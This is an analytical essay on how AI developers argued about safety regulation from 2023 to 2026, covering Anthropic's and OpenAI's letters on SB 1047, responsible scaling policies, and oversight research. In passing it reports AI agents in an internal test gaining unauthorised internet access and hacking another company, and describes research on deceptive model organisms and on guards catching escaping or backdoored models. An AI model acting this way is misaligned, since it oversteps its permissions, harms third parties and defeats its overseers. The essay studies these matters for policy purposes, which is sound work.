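Anthropic answered the same request in its *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023). It described tests for dangerous capabilities as a "nascent area of research" but still wanted the government to make companies disclose their test methods and results, register large training runs in advance, and submit models to outside attack-testing before release. It used the word "premature" only for laws requiring interpretable models, meaning models whose inner workings people can explain. Anthropic wrote that no developer could comply with such a law and that nobody yet knew how to measure interpretability. This is the strongest form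 of the nascency argument because Anthropic identifies a particular mandate, explains why it would fail, and indicates what would have to change.

Critics can also find support in the same document. In it, Anthropic told officials that they must rely on existing tools, including Constitutional AI, until interpretability matures. But it also asked for new legal duties.

Yew and Judge date OpenAI's remark that the science of AI risk evaluations is "nascent" to 2023, but OpenAI (2024) made it on 27 March 2024, in a comment to the NTIA on open model weights, the files that let anyone run a trained model. In the same comment, the company backed the "voluntary innovation-friendly and science-first approach" of the US AI Safety Institute. This consultation and the earlier one asked different questions, so OpenAI's shift from licences to voluntary work may not mark a change of mind. Still, it called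 the science nascent when it backed the voluntary approach, not when it backed licences.

### Anthropic's two letters on SB 1047

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required companies to adopt a written safety and security protocol for any model that cost more than $100 million to train. On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of a legislative committee that it would support the bill only with amendments. The company accepted the need for regulation and wrote that the private sector lacks adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks.

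Anthropic's main objection was to "pre-harm enforcement", under which the state could sue a company for large penalties over an inadequate protocol even if nothing had gone wrong. It noted that its leaders had spent months drafting its own safety framework, and that the first product launch under that framework uncovered many ambiguities. The company wrote that such protocols were still "wet clay" and that prescribing them early risked "locking the industry in" to poor practices.

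Anthropic proposed that companies publish a protocol whose contents the state would not dictate. Before any harm occurred, the state could act if a company failed to publish or follow its protocol, lied about it, or posed an imminent catastrophic risk. After a catastrophe, meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, a court would consider the protocol's quality when deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care.

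Legislators then accepted many of Anthropic's requests and passed over others:

| Provision | Anthropic's request in July | Anthropic's view of the amended bill in August |
|---|---|---|
| New regulator, the Frontier Model Division | Abolish it | Gone, but another agency has some of its powers |
| Enforcement before harm | Limit it to the cases above | Much narrower, though the attorney general can still seek injunctions |
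| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, up from 72 hours | Still too short |
| Whistleblower protections | Narrow them | Still too broad |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | Remove them | Still in the bill |

The last three requests have little to do with immature science. There may be good arguments for each, but a company in a long-established industry could also want a longer reporting deadline.

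In a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August, signed by Amodei, Anthropic (2024) wrote that the benefits of the amended SB 1047 "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain. Amodei's warning against legislating "too prescriptively, too early" appears in the letter's list of the bill's benefits, although Yew and Judge treat it as anti-regulatory. Amodei then argued that, because the field is young, it helps to push companies to develop the science, and that the bill would do so by requiring protocols and making them count in decisions about liability.

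Amodei also put dates on the argument, which few people who make it do. He estimated that serious misuse of AI could come in as little as one to three years, and that a prescriptive framework might make sense in as little as two to three. The danger could therefore arrive a year before the detailed rules, so he proposed passing adaptable rules in the meantime. His estimate put the earliest date for prescriptive rules at August 2026. His call in June 2026 for mandatory testing and a government power to block deployments, reported in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), roughly fits that timetable.

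Anthropic later described SB 1047 more harshly, however. When it endorsed a successor bill, SB 53, in 2025, it praised the new bill's disclosure duties in contrast to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. That description may be fair to SB 1047's first draft, but Amodei had written that the amended version let companies decide the details of their protocols.

### OpenAI's opposition and its former employees' reply

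OpenAI publicly opposed SB 1047 on the same day that Amodei wrote to Newsom, but it didn't rely on the nascency argument. In OpenAI's letter (2024), chief strategy officer Jason Kwon argued that national security and competition with China call for federal rules, that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation, and that companies might leave California. He proposed no amendments. Wiener responded that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That is slightly unfair, since Kwon objected to state agencies enforcing protocols on chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

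Kwon also cited AI companies' voluntary commitments to the White House as part of the federal effort already under way. Here a developer used self-governance to argue against a binding bill, much as the critics allege, though it cited no oversight research.

A day later, two former employees, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), replied in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* that OpenAI's complaints "don't seem in good faith". They argued that the federal measures OpenAI pointed to would not protect whistleblowers or stop a company from releasing a dangerous product. Congress had shown no willingness to act, they wrote, and could override a California law later if it did. OpenAI had already voluntarily agreed to most of the bill's requirements, so the main change would be that it could be held to them. OpenAI had also warned that companies might leave over the EU's AI Act, but it had stayed, and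 SB 1047 would apply to any company doing business in California. They contrasted OpenAI's response with that of Anthropic, which had raised specific concerns, asked for changes and then judged the result likely to be beneficial.

Digital Trends' *Former OpenAI researchers call out company regulatory hypocrisy* reports that OpenAI disputed a "mischaracterization of our position". A company can sincerely prefer one federal law to many state laws, and the licensing OpenAI had supported in 2023 was by a federal agency. But the three federal bills that Kwon said OpenAI supported would, by Kwon's description, back a government safety institute, widen access to research resources and fund AI education. None of them resembles the 2023 licensing proposal. This makes OpenAI's preference for federal law look less like a preference for federal duties on itself, though it doesn't prove bad faith.

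Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024), in an interview in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that the plan in 2022 had been for companies to evaluate long-term risks, make voluntary commitments about dangerous thresholds and let legislators use the results as a template. That plan is close to the developers' case. Kokotajlo accepted it but accused OpenAI of abandoning it when the time for legislation came.

### What immature science can justify

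On the day that OpenAI called risk evaluation nascent, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI, made much the same point to the same agency. MIRI wrote in its *Response to NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024) that no method could reliably determine a model's capabilities before training or rule out unexpected ones afterwards. It concluded that officials should be more cautious, because nobody can take back model weights once they are released.

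The state of the science cannot settle this disagreement. Immature science is compatible with delaying a law, with requiring disclosure, and with halting development until the science improves. To reach delay, the nascency argument needs another premise: that waiting will do less harm than an early, imperfect rule. In rough form, waiting is better when

cost of the early rule > chance of disaster during the wait × damage × share of the damage the rule would prevent

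A hypothetical rule would cost $50 million, and a disaster with a 5% chance of happening while the legislature waits would cause $10 billion in damage. If the rule would prevent a tenth of that damage, its expected benefit equals its cost. If it would prevent a fifth, its expected benefit is $100 million, and the legislature should act now.

The field's immaturity affects this comparison in opposing ways. Lawmakers who don't know which safeguard works may require a useless one, which lowers the share of disasters prevented and favours waiting. But the same ignorance makes it harder to be confident that disaster is unlikely, which favours acting. A halt would work even if nobody knew which safeguard to choose, though it would be far more burdensome. Disclosure is a relatively light burden and, on the argument Casper and colleagues make for process rules, can shorten the wait to learn which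 safeguards work.

The best argument for waiting is that bad laws last. Amodei warned that one of the worst outcomes for the field would be for people to associate preventing catastrophe with burdensome or illogical rules. One clumsy law could then leave too little support to pass a good one. In July 2024 Anthropic also judged that most systems at the time could not yet cause catastrophic harm, which made a short delay seem low-risk.

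But Anthropic itself told governments in October 2024 to act within eighteen months, warning in *Anthropic—The case for targeted regulation* that delay could lead to "knee-jerk regulation". Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 a month earlier. The eighteen months ended in spring 2026 without a comprehensive federal law.

That summer OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in an internal test had gained unauthorised internet access and hacked another company, Hugging Face. California officials said the incident fell below the reporting threshold of SB 53, which Newsom had signed in 2025, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A former OpenAI employee told the site that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident, but he wrote the bill and was running for Congress at the time. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members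 of Congress who had opposed the bill, said they had no regrets.

The incident is stronger evidence against narrow reporting duties than against waiting to write rules about techniques. SB 53 lacked the annual outside audits in SB 1047, and its reporting rules did not cover the hack. Lawmakers could require audits or wider reporting before researchers know whether debate works on superhuman models.

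The case for waiting also depends on the science catching up. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, says that companies may increasingly have to consider AI capabilities that undermine the reliability of their tests. If models improve faster than the tests do, the field could be as immature in five years as it is now, and without an end date, the same argument for waiting would still apply.

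### Outcomes that people cannot check

Rules based on outcomes suit a fast-moving field, because a company that finds a better method can switch to it at once. Anthropic's July proposal shows how hard such rules are to write. It would make a company share liability if its protocol fell short of "best practices or relevant standards" and the shortfall contributed to a catastrophe, but Anthropic wrote in the same letter that best practices are still a matter of original research. It expected them to emerge as companies published and revised their protocols. Until then, courts would have to work out the standard after a catastrophe. Liability also deters less when the damage could exceed everything the company owns.

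Scalable oversight raises a further difficulty because no regulator can confirm that a company has met the required outcome where reviewers can't judge a model's work. The regulator would have to assess the company's process instead, by checking whether it used any oversight method, how often that method failed on problems with known answers, and whether outsiders got the same result. A law could require all of this without naming a technique. Yet Anthropic asked California to lower its expectations for independently reproducible tests, partly because a company can't specify every test before a training run that lasts months.

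Anthropic acknowledged in October 2024 that transparency alone would let companies "simply declare very weak safety and security practices", and argued that the law should also reward better ones. Its July 2025 proposal included publication requirements, self-certification and a ban on false statements, but no reward for better practices. The company called that proposal a first step.

### Developers, investors and business lobbies

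Opponents of almost any AI law can also call it premature, so the word doesn't show how much their positions differ. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called SB 1047's requirements premature a day after Amodei found that the bill would probably do more good than harm. In the 2023 consultation, OpenAI supported licences and Anthropic supported registration, while the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) wanted a flexible framework driven by a voluntary process. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a campaign group, argued instead in its *NTIA Request for Comment* (2023) that accountability measures have no meaningful effect without legal standards and enforceable remedies.

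Investors relied less on arguments about the state of the science. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that SB 1047 would hinder innovation and investment, weaken America's technological lead and put arbitrary obstacles in front of a competitive industry. Those objections apply to most binding rules at any stage of the research, so better oversight methods would not resolve them.

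Eight California members of Congress opposed SB 1047 and dismissed the dangers it was meant to address as "hypothetical", but one of them, Khanna, now wants a federal institute with power to regulate reinforcement learning. The developers also disagree about how much power to give up. *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, highlights a difference between their June 2026 proposals: Anthropic would let the government block a deployment, while OpenAI would not give its evaluator that power.

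## The case that demonstrations make binding rules easier to adopt

Some people who want binding law also welcome companies' voluntary safety work. They agree with the critics that self-governance is not enough, but they expect published methods and voluntary frameworks to make a law easier to pass. Their feasibility argument is that politicians will more readily require a safeguard once somebody has shown that it works at a bearable cost.

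### What a working method gives a legislature

Suppose a bill would require AI companies to run an independent check on all the code their models write. If nobody has built such a check, opponents can say that compliance is impossible, as Anthropic said in 2023 about laws requiring interpretable models. They can't say that once a company runs the check every day, and legislative staff can then adapt the company's description of the procedure and ask what it costs.

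One Anthropic employee who has followed policy discussions reports that officials care enormously about whether a safety practice would hold the industry back, and find it much easier to require what developers already do than what nobody does. This is one person's impression, and Anthropic would gain if the law copied its existing practice. But that interest also helps explain why the argument could be right, since a company that already pays for a safeguard has a reason to want its competitors to pay for it too.

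Since May 2025, Anthropic has applied stricter safeguards to some of its models, including automated filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. When it announced the third version of its safety framework, the company said it had found these safeguards feasible at reasonable cost (Anthropic, 2026). Some other companies have introduced similar filters. A legislator who wanted to require them could point to a working system. However, the filters guard against misuse by people, not against the failures that scalable oversight is meant to catch.

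Laws on dangerous technologies often set numerical limits, and oversight research has begun to produce numbers. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* that the United States requires nuclear reactors to keep core damage below one event in 10,000 years. They tried to estimate failure rates for a chain of supervision, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes trusted and oversees the next. Every step must succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Three steps with a 90% chance each give 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%.

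Engels and colleagues estimated the strength of each link by having language models play four games in which a guard tries to catch, contain or see through an opponent. They rated the players on the Elo scale from chess, on which a player 400 points ahead should win about ten games in eleven. They then calculated how often a chain of the best length would succeed against a model 400 points above the first guard in general ability.

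| Game | Guard's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated scenario | 9.4% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden malicious behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Mafia | Identify a secret enemy among the players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |

Debate looks best, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. Success generally falls further as the gap in ability widens. The games are also much simpler than real supervision, and the opponents behaved deceptively only because they were prompted to. No legislature could put these figures into a statute, but they give an idea of what a numerical requirement for oversight might look like and how far the methods were from the reliability that the law requires of a reactor.

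Casper and colleagues warn that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect certain risks. The feasibility argument leads to similar neglect, because a legislature that requires only what has been shown to work will not address dangers without a proven remedy, such as the loss of control over superhuman systems.

### Voluntary frameworks as first drafts of law

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2018 debate paper, applied the argument to companies' own safety frameworks, then usually called "responsible scaling policies". In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano (2023) wrote that these policies are no substitute for law because some companies will not adopt one, outsiders will probably not be able to supervise those that do, and the public should demand more safety than developers will volunteer.

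Christiano nevertheless expected the voluntary policies to make effective regulation more likely. He thought they would give governments information about existing practice, which could inform a law or help to justify one, and would make serious precautions seem legitimate. Companies would also develop the procedures and experience that many kinds of regulation need. He admitted that he was no expert on politics and relied partly on his impression that people with more policy experience agreed. He said he would have significant reservations about the policies if he thought they made regulation harder.

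METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes how voluntary policies might become law. Several developers adopt policies, outsiders compare and criticise them, and the developers learn which details cause trouble by running the tests. Regulators can then start from field-tested practices and hire people who have carried them out. METR expected outsiders to seek higher standards than the companies had set. A month after publication, it revised the page because readers worried that people would think it was recommending these policies instead of regulation. METR now says on the page that it does not intend them as a substitute. Even supporters of the feasibility argument therefore saw that a voluntary policy could have the reassuring effect that critics describe.

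OpenAI published its own framework in December 2023. The company would score a model's risks in several categories as low, medium, high or critical. It would release only models that scored medium or lower, and would stop developing a model if it could not bring the risk below critical. Aleksander Mądry, OpenAI's head of preparedness, hoped every company would do some form of this and added that it could also be a template for regulation, according to Axios' *OpenAI touts 'scientific approach' to measure catastrophic risk*.

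A legislature could take much of such a document, including the categories, the scale and two thresholds with consequences attached, but it would have to change who decides. Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive made the day-to-day decisions and the board could overrule them. A law would need to give a regulator access to the evidence behind the scores and penalize companies that ignored the scores. Companies would probably resist these provisions most, as Anthropic's objections to early enforcement under SB 1047 suggest, and a company's framework offers little help in writing them.

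Company frameworks may not be the best draft of a binding rule. *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong* (2023) contrasts them with nuclear regulation, in which the authorities set a numerical limit and designers have to meet it. The limit is one accident in 10,000 years, and the best operating plants do about a hundred times better. This suggests that a binding number can make an industry much safer, though nuclear engineers could calculate the risk of an accident, and AI developers have no comparable methods yet.

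### Objections to Christiano

*Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) calls voluntary commitments an inappropriate and insufficient response to the risk of extinction. It proposes a global cap on the computing power used to train a model, and a duty to show that risks stay below acceptable levels. Neither measure requires a company to have tried it first.

Readers who replied to *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* disagreed about how politics works. One thought that responsible scaling policies could either become more concrete and enter law, or turn out to be safety-washing, offering "the illusion of a plan". Which outcome seemed more likely would depend on how much a person trusted the companies. Another replied that motives matter little, because anyone can ask directly whether a given policy makes good legislation easier or harder.

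That reader thought the main question was whether political opportunities are scarce. If a legislature will act on AI only once in a decade, a weak law modelled on company policy wastes the chance. If laws tend to accumulate, even a weak one is useful, because it is much easier to give an existing agency more powers than to abolish it. The reader favoured the second view, and advised companies to leave obvious gaps in their policies for regulation to fill and not to overstate what they can measure. California's experience partly supports both views. Legislators got a second chance after the veto of SB 1047, but the law they then passed lacked the earlier bill's outside audits.

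Other readers worried about dangers that nobody has thought of. Rules modelled on company tests would cover the risks for which there is evidence and might miss the rest, so one reader wanted to move the burden of proof onto developers. Christiano agreed that unknown dangers are a valid concern but replied that nobody can move the burden of proof just by declaring it moved. Governments still need persuading, and a specific policy, unlike a vague promise of safety, gives outsiders something to criticise.

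Christiano estimated that a very good policy, implemented effectively, might cut risk tenfold. A sceptical reader forecast that even a strong international treaty would reduce the chance of catastrophe only from about 60% to 50%. Christiano then explained that his estimate assumed international coordination to regulate AI. Someone who read the post without the replies could easily think that voluntary policies alone would achieve a reduction Christiano expected only with governments' help. He had himself worried that the word "responsible" in the policies' name might give people a false sense of security.

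### How the prediction had fared by 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic judged its own framework a partial success. The company wrote that the framework had informed early laws requiring large developers to publish their own frameworks. Anthropic had also hoped that when a model reached a dangerous capability, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it wrote that this had not happened. Its biology tests showed why. Models came to pass most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too limited to show that it was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

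Many people had read earlier versions of Anthropic's policy as a promise to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic also moved away from that promise. In the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a 2026 forum post about the change, one longtime defender of these policies wrote that the theory behind them had always depended on turning them into regulation, which was now "extremely unlikely". Another commenter told a critic of the policies that the critic's view had held up better than the commenter's own.

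Anthropic and the disappointed defenders were judging different parts of the framework. Legislatures had copied the duty to have and publish a safety framework, but not the conditional duty to stop. The feasibility argument would roughly predict this, since companies had shown that they could publish frameworks and none had shown what it costs to pause. The pessimists may also have given up too early, since four months later Anthropic asked for the government to have the power to block deployments.

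### Failures as evidence for law

Another argument holds that research helps regulation most when it shows supervision failing. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2023), a research agenda from Anthropic staff, proposes deliberately building models with dangerous traits, such as one that behaves well in training but pursues another goal after release. Researchers could then test whether scalable oversight catches the deception.

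The agenda also has a political purpose. Its proponents expected that people worried about AI might one day have to ask companies and governments for a large sacrifice, such as a pause, and that the sacrifice would grow as AI became more valuable. They wanted evidence strong enough to produce a scientific consensus like the one that certain chemicals damage the ozone layer.

The strength of the evidence depends on how much the researchers did to cause the failure. A model trained to deceive shows only that deception is possible. If deception appears during ordinary training, companies may already be at risk of producing it. The most worrying result would be a model that still deceives after training designed to prevent it. Legislators need to know which of these results an experiment produced.

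Failed experiments will probably move officials more than successful ones. A success suggests that a remedy exists, but also that companies may adopt it without a law, while a failure offers no such reassurance. Failures also support different laws. If debate stops working on stronger models, requiring companies to use it makes little sense, but the case for outside testing, incident reports or a cap on training becomes stronger.

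Companies may be reluctant to supply this evidence. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) suggests that research on deliberately misaligned models may make companies nervous because it could bring new regulation. It could also bring liability, since a court may more readily find a company negligent if there is proof that it knew of a danger. These risks have not always deterred companies. Anthropic staff proposed this research themselves, and OpenAI published its poor results on reward modelling. A company's reluctance also depends on what it expects to find. If researchers tried hard to produce a deceptive model and failed, that would be an argument for lighter rules.

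### If safety research stays optional

One forum writer argues that safety research can make matters worse where no law requires companies to use it. This uneven-adoption argument has four premises:

1. Companies with more capable models improve them faster, because they attract more investment and can use the models in their own research.
2. Cautious companies improve their models more slowly, because safety tests take time and a failed test can mean retraining.
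3. Reckless companies are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
4. Without a strong push for law, cautious companies adopt more of the new safety methods than reckless ones do.

Each new method then slows the cautious companies a little more and, by the first premise, the difference grows until a reckless company leads. The writer concludes that the leading company will be most reckless when research is strong and law is weak, more so even than when both are weak.

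The third premise is true almost by definition. The writer considers the second premise the weakest and concedes that the top companies currently have similar capabilities despite different attitudes to safety. Some methods, such as automated code review, may speed a company up. The fourth premise is partly true at best, since Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own. But copying a framework takes little effort, and the argument depends only on uneven adoption of methods that slow a company down.

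METR had foreseen the problem in 2023 and suggested an escape clause. A company could keep going if rivals posed an unacceptable risk and it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation, but it would have to state openly that its development was no longer safe. Anthropic loosened its commitments before it reached that point, partly because it thought the strictest safeguards might be impossible without collective action. The uneven-adoption argument predicts that a cautious company will fall behind, but in this case the company relaxed its rules instead.

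That outcome is also a problem for the feasibility argument, because a voluntary practice can serve as a model for law only while somebody still follows it. If legislators are slow, the example may be gone before they act. The forum writer does not want less research as such, and says the best outcome would be for researchers and policymakers to work together to impose the methods on every company.

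### A simple model of the disagreement

A demonstration can make a law look more worthwhile and less necessary at the same time. A simple model, offered only as an illustration with invented numbers, shows how the two effects compete:

gain from a mandate = H × e × (1 − q)

H is the harm at stake, e is the share of that harm the method prevents, and q is the probability the official assigns to companies adopting the method without a mandate. If q is 1, a mandate adds nothing. Suppose H is 100 and compliance costs 16 in the same units.

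| Situation | e | q | Gain | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the demonstration | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18 | 2 |
| Demonstration that reassures the official a lot | 0.5 | 0.7 | 15 | −1 |
| Demonstration that reassures the official a little | 0.5 | 0.3 | 35 | 19 |

The method improves equally in both demonstrations. In the first, the official becomes so confident of voluntary adoption that a mandate no longer seems worth its cost. In the second, the mandate goes from barely worthwhile to clearly worthwhile. With e at 0.5, the tipping point is q = 0.68. Experiments on support for regulation can help show how far q actually moves.

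Reassurance is harmful here only if the official is wrong about how many companies will adopt the improved method without a law. If 70% adopt it, as the official expects, it prevents 35 units of harm, more than the 20 that the old method would have prevented in universal use. If only 10% adopt it, it prevents 5, and the official has turned down a mandate that would have prevented another 45.

The argument from failure depends on H, the official's estimate of the harm. If an alarming experiment raises H to 150 and leaves e and q at their starting values, the gain rises from 18 to 27. But if the same experiment shows that the method prevents only 5% of the harm, the gain from requiring that method drops to 6.75.

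Several of the model's simplifications could reverse its results. It holds the compliance cost at 16, although feasibility advocates expect a demonstration to reduce the cost or at least the uncertainty about it. At a cost of 10, the mandate would survive even the more reassuring demonstration. The model also assumes that adoption by 70% of companies removes 70% of the preventable harm. If the danger comes mainly from the least careful company, as in the uneven-adoption argument, the remaining 30% of companies could account for nearly all of that harm. The model also ignores companies that adopt a method because they fear a law and drop it once the threat has passed, and officials who vote with their party regardless of how the costs and benefits compare.

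## What developers told governments, 2023–2026

The critics' first premise is that developers present oversight research to officials as a sign that the risks of advanced AI are under control. Companies have published enough letters, statements and testimony for anyone to check whether a company cites oversight or alignment research, whether it argues against binding rules, and whether it uses the research to support that argument.

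Critics could make their case with less evidence than the third question requires, because an official may be reassured just by reading about promising research next to a list of voluntary commitments. But a company that thought its research made a law unnecessary would have strong reason to tell lawmakers so, and its letters to them are the natural place to look for that argument.

### 2023: research beside commitments

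In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) promised the Biden administration that they would test models before release, protect model weights and report their systems' limitations. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), they also promised to prioritise research on "the societal risks that AI systems can pose", such as discrimination and loss of privacy. The document doesn't mention supervising systems that people cannot check. The administration announced at the same time that it would pursue bipartisan legislation, so it wasn't offering the commitments as an alternative to law.

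A month earlier, Anthropic (2023) had come closer to the link that critics describe. Its comment to the NTIA advised the government to fund interpretability research through grants to universities, non-profits and companies, "without yet mandating" fully interpretable systems. However, Anthropic advised waiting because the research was weak, whereas critics describe companies that cite the research as strong. Anthropic also wanted the government to require adversarial testing by outsiders, but only once good external options existed, because almost all the skilled testers worked inside private AI companies.

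In autumn 2023, as the British government prepared to host a summit on AI safety, it asked leading companies to describe their policies in nine areas. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists "prioritising research on risks posed by AI" as one of the nine. Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023) uses the same nine headings. The questionnaire's layout partly explains why research appears within a few paragraphs of voluntary commitments in these answers.

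OpenAI (2023) was frank about oversight in its answer, warning that techniques such as reinforcement learning from human feedback "will not work for superintelligence". It had set up a team called Superalignment to solve the problem within four years, and planned to give this work 20% of the computing power it had secured by June 2023. US senators asked about that pledge in 2024. Officials who read the answer would have learned that a central safety problem was unsolved. It might still have reassured them, because a deadline, named leaders and a budget can suggest that a problem will be solved on time.

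In its answer to the British government, OpenAI also called the empirical understanding of catastrophic risk "nascent". It concluded only that it should keep updating its own risk assessments, and made no argument about law. Five months later, it used the same word when it backed a voluntary approach to open models.

Google DeepMind (2023) mentioned teams working to align advanced systems with human interests, and admitted that designing safety frameworks for future models involved "significant, open scientific challenges". It favoured "proportionate and risk-based" governance that would not needlessly stifle innovation, and suggested that its work with a government taskforce on evaluations and researchers' access to models could inform that governance. This is closer to the feasibility argument than to the critics' account, because the company expected its work to help officials write rules.

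Microsoft (2023) supported a "globally coordinated licensing regime" for highly capable models, a position far from self-governance. Its public summary, *Progress with our AI commitments* (2023), listed research among the steps that advanced its White House commitments. Microsoft had recently made grants to 125 projects at 75 institutions in 13 countries. The grant programme covers beneficial uses of AI and scientific discovery as well as safety and alignment, and the summary gives no breakdown, so a hurried reader could easily take 125 for the number of safety projects.

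Meta (2023) described no oversight research. Its research section described a programme in which companies and policymakers try out draft rules together. Meta said that the White House commitments "strike a reasonable balance" between present concerns and future risks, and that its own guides and technical papers show how companies can release AI products with safety in mind. Of these four answers, Meta's comes closest to a case for self-governance. But it relies on documentation for existing products, and Meta called the commitments an important first step.

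Publishing the answers let outsiders compare the companies, much as METR hoped that publishing safety frameworks would. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at Cambridge, scored the answers against a set of best practices and gave Anthropic 82% and Amazon 58%. Amazon lost points partly because it had not committed to third-party audits. These scores measure only what the companies wrote about themselves. *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies*, a forum post from the eve of the summit, noted that company policy doesn't address some priorities, such as the need for governments to have their own plan in case nobody can deal with the risks before dangerous systems become widely available.

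The British government was not planning a law at the time. Its *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* notes that the government's list of good practices was not "government policy that must be enacted". Quartz's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance* reported that binding regulation was not among the summit's goals, and that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak wanted to understand AI fully before regulating it. Sunak was making the nascency argument himself. He probably did not get the idea from the companies' answers, which were published five days before the summit opened, but he could have got it from earlier conversations with them.

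### Two statements to the Senate

On 6 December 2023 Anthropic and OpenAI gave written statements to a US Senate forum on AI risk. Under the heading "Scalable Oversight", Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that having AI systems help with supervision was "already showing promise" through reinforcement learning from human feedback and Constitutional AI, but that there was much more to do before such techniques would be reliable with human-level systems (Kaplan 2023, *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*).

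This passage is the best support from 2023 for the first premise, because it presented oversight research to legislators as a partial success. That description was a little generous, since OpenAI had told the British government six weeks earlier that reinforcement learning from human feedback would fail on systems much smarter than their supervisors. Kaplan put the promise before the limitation in the same sentence, and a senator's aide could easily have copied out only the promise.

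Kaplan hoped that safety frameworks like Anthropic's would be a "valuable prototype and test case" for regulation, so he was making the feasibility argument directly to a legislature rather than using the research to argue against regulation. He also told the senators that Anthropic's framework implicitly required the company to pause training if its safety procedures fell behind. Anthropic could change that promise without outside approval, and has since moved away from it.

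In *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*, submitted to the same forum, Mądry (2023) mentioned alignment research only briefly, listing "improving alignment methods" alongside work on bias, hallucination and misuse. OpenAI published its weak-to-strong paper that month, but he did not mention it. He wrote mainly about measuring catastrophic risks and the framework OpenAI was drafting, and described all this as one more way of meeting the July commitments. Critics may be right that such a list leaves a reassuring impression, but Mądry expressed no view on legislation and did not argue that the commitments or the research made a law unnecessary.

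### 2025: a more confident tone, and opposition to approvals

OpenAI wrote even less about unsolved problems before the Paris AI summit of February 2025. *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* covers alignment research in part of one sentence, which describes teams that "ensure the safety, robustness and reliability of AI models" and study systems that consistently follow human intent. OpenAI left out the Superalignment team, the computing pledge and the warning that existing methods would fail on superintelligence. It also sounded more certain of the research than before. The European Parliament's archivists likewise used "ensures" to describe Claude's constitution, and the word is too strong in both cases. The update does not mention binding rules.

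A company can also cite its existing practice when it supports a law. In 2025 Anthropic told California's working group on AI that many of the group's draft recommendations "already reflect industry best practices". It also said that governments could still play a constructive role in making companies more transparent.

Sam Altman was much less welcoming to new rules when he testified to the Senate in May 2025. *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes some of the exchanges and paraphrases the rest. Asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology should set standards for AI, Altman replied: "I don’t think we need it. It can be helpful." He told another senator that "some policy is good" but that he had become more afraid of it going too far. He also called one kind of requirement "disastrous", though the two summaries that thezvi reproduces differ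 on which kind. In one, it is a requirement that developers vet their systems before release. In the other, it is government approval before release, which is a far heavier burden.

Two years earlier, Altman had proposed to the Senate an agency that could grant and revoke licences for powerful AI systems. If progress in oversight had convinced him that licences were no longer needed, this hearing was a good opportunity to say so. In the remarks quoted, he talked about American innovation, infrastructure and the risk of making "a silly mistake". thezvi guesses that Altman was representing his business and adapting to a changed political mood.

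The hearing also provides a rare record of legislators' reactions. After the opening statements, Senator Tim Sheehy of Montana thanked the witnesses and said that their testimony "certainly makes me sleep better at night", given his worries about the killer machines of the *Terminator* films. He may have been joking. By thezvi's account, the witnesses had been talking about chips, energy and competition with China. Later Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, described the board through which Microsoft and OpenAI jointly review new models, and Senator John Hickenlooper answered, "Good. I like that." Officials do sometimes express relief at what companies tell them, but these two did so without hearing about any oversight research. Neither remark shows that a senator had given up on passing a law.

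### 2026: developers ask for mandatory rules

Altman was still resisting government approvals in June 2026, when he used meetings in Washington to urge Congress not to make companies obtain federal permission before releasing a model, according to *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026). He wanted more money for testing at the Department of Commerce, along with scientists who understand cybersecurity and biological weapons. His proposal would have strengthened government testing without giving testers the power to block a release. President Trump had just signed an executive order asking companies to voluntarily submit models for up to 30 days of government testing before full release.

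Altman's statement fits the critics' account better than most of the earlier ones, since he offered scientific work instead of a power to block. But that work was the government's own testing, and he wanted more of it because the risks needed watching. He did not cite any company's success in supervising its models.

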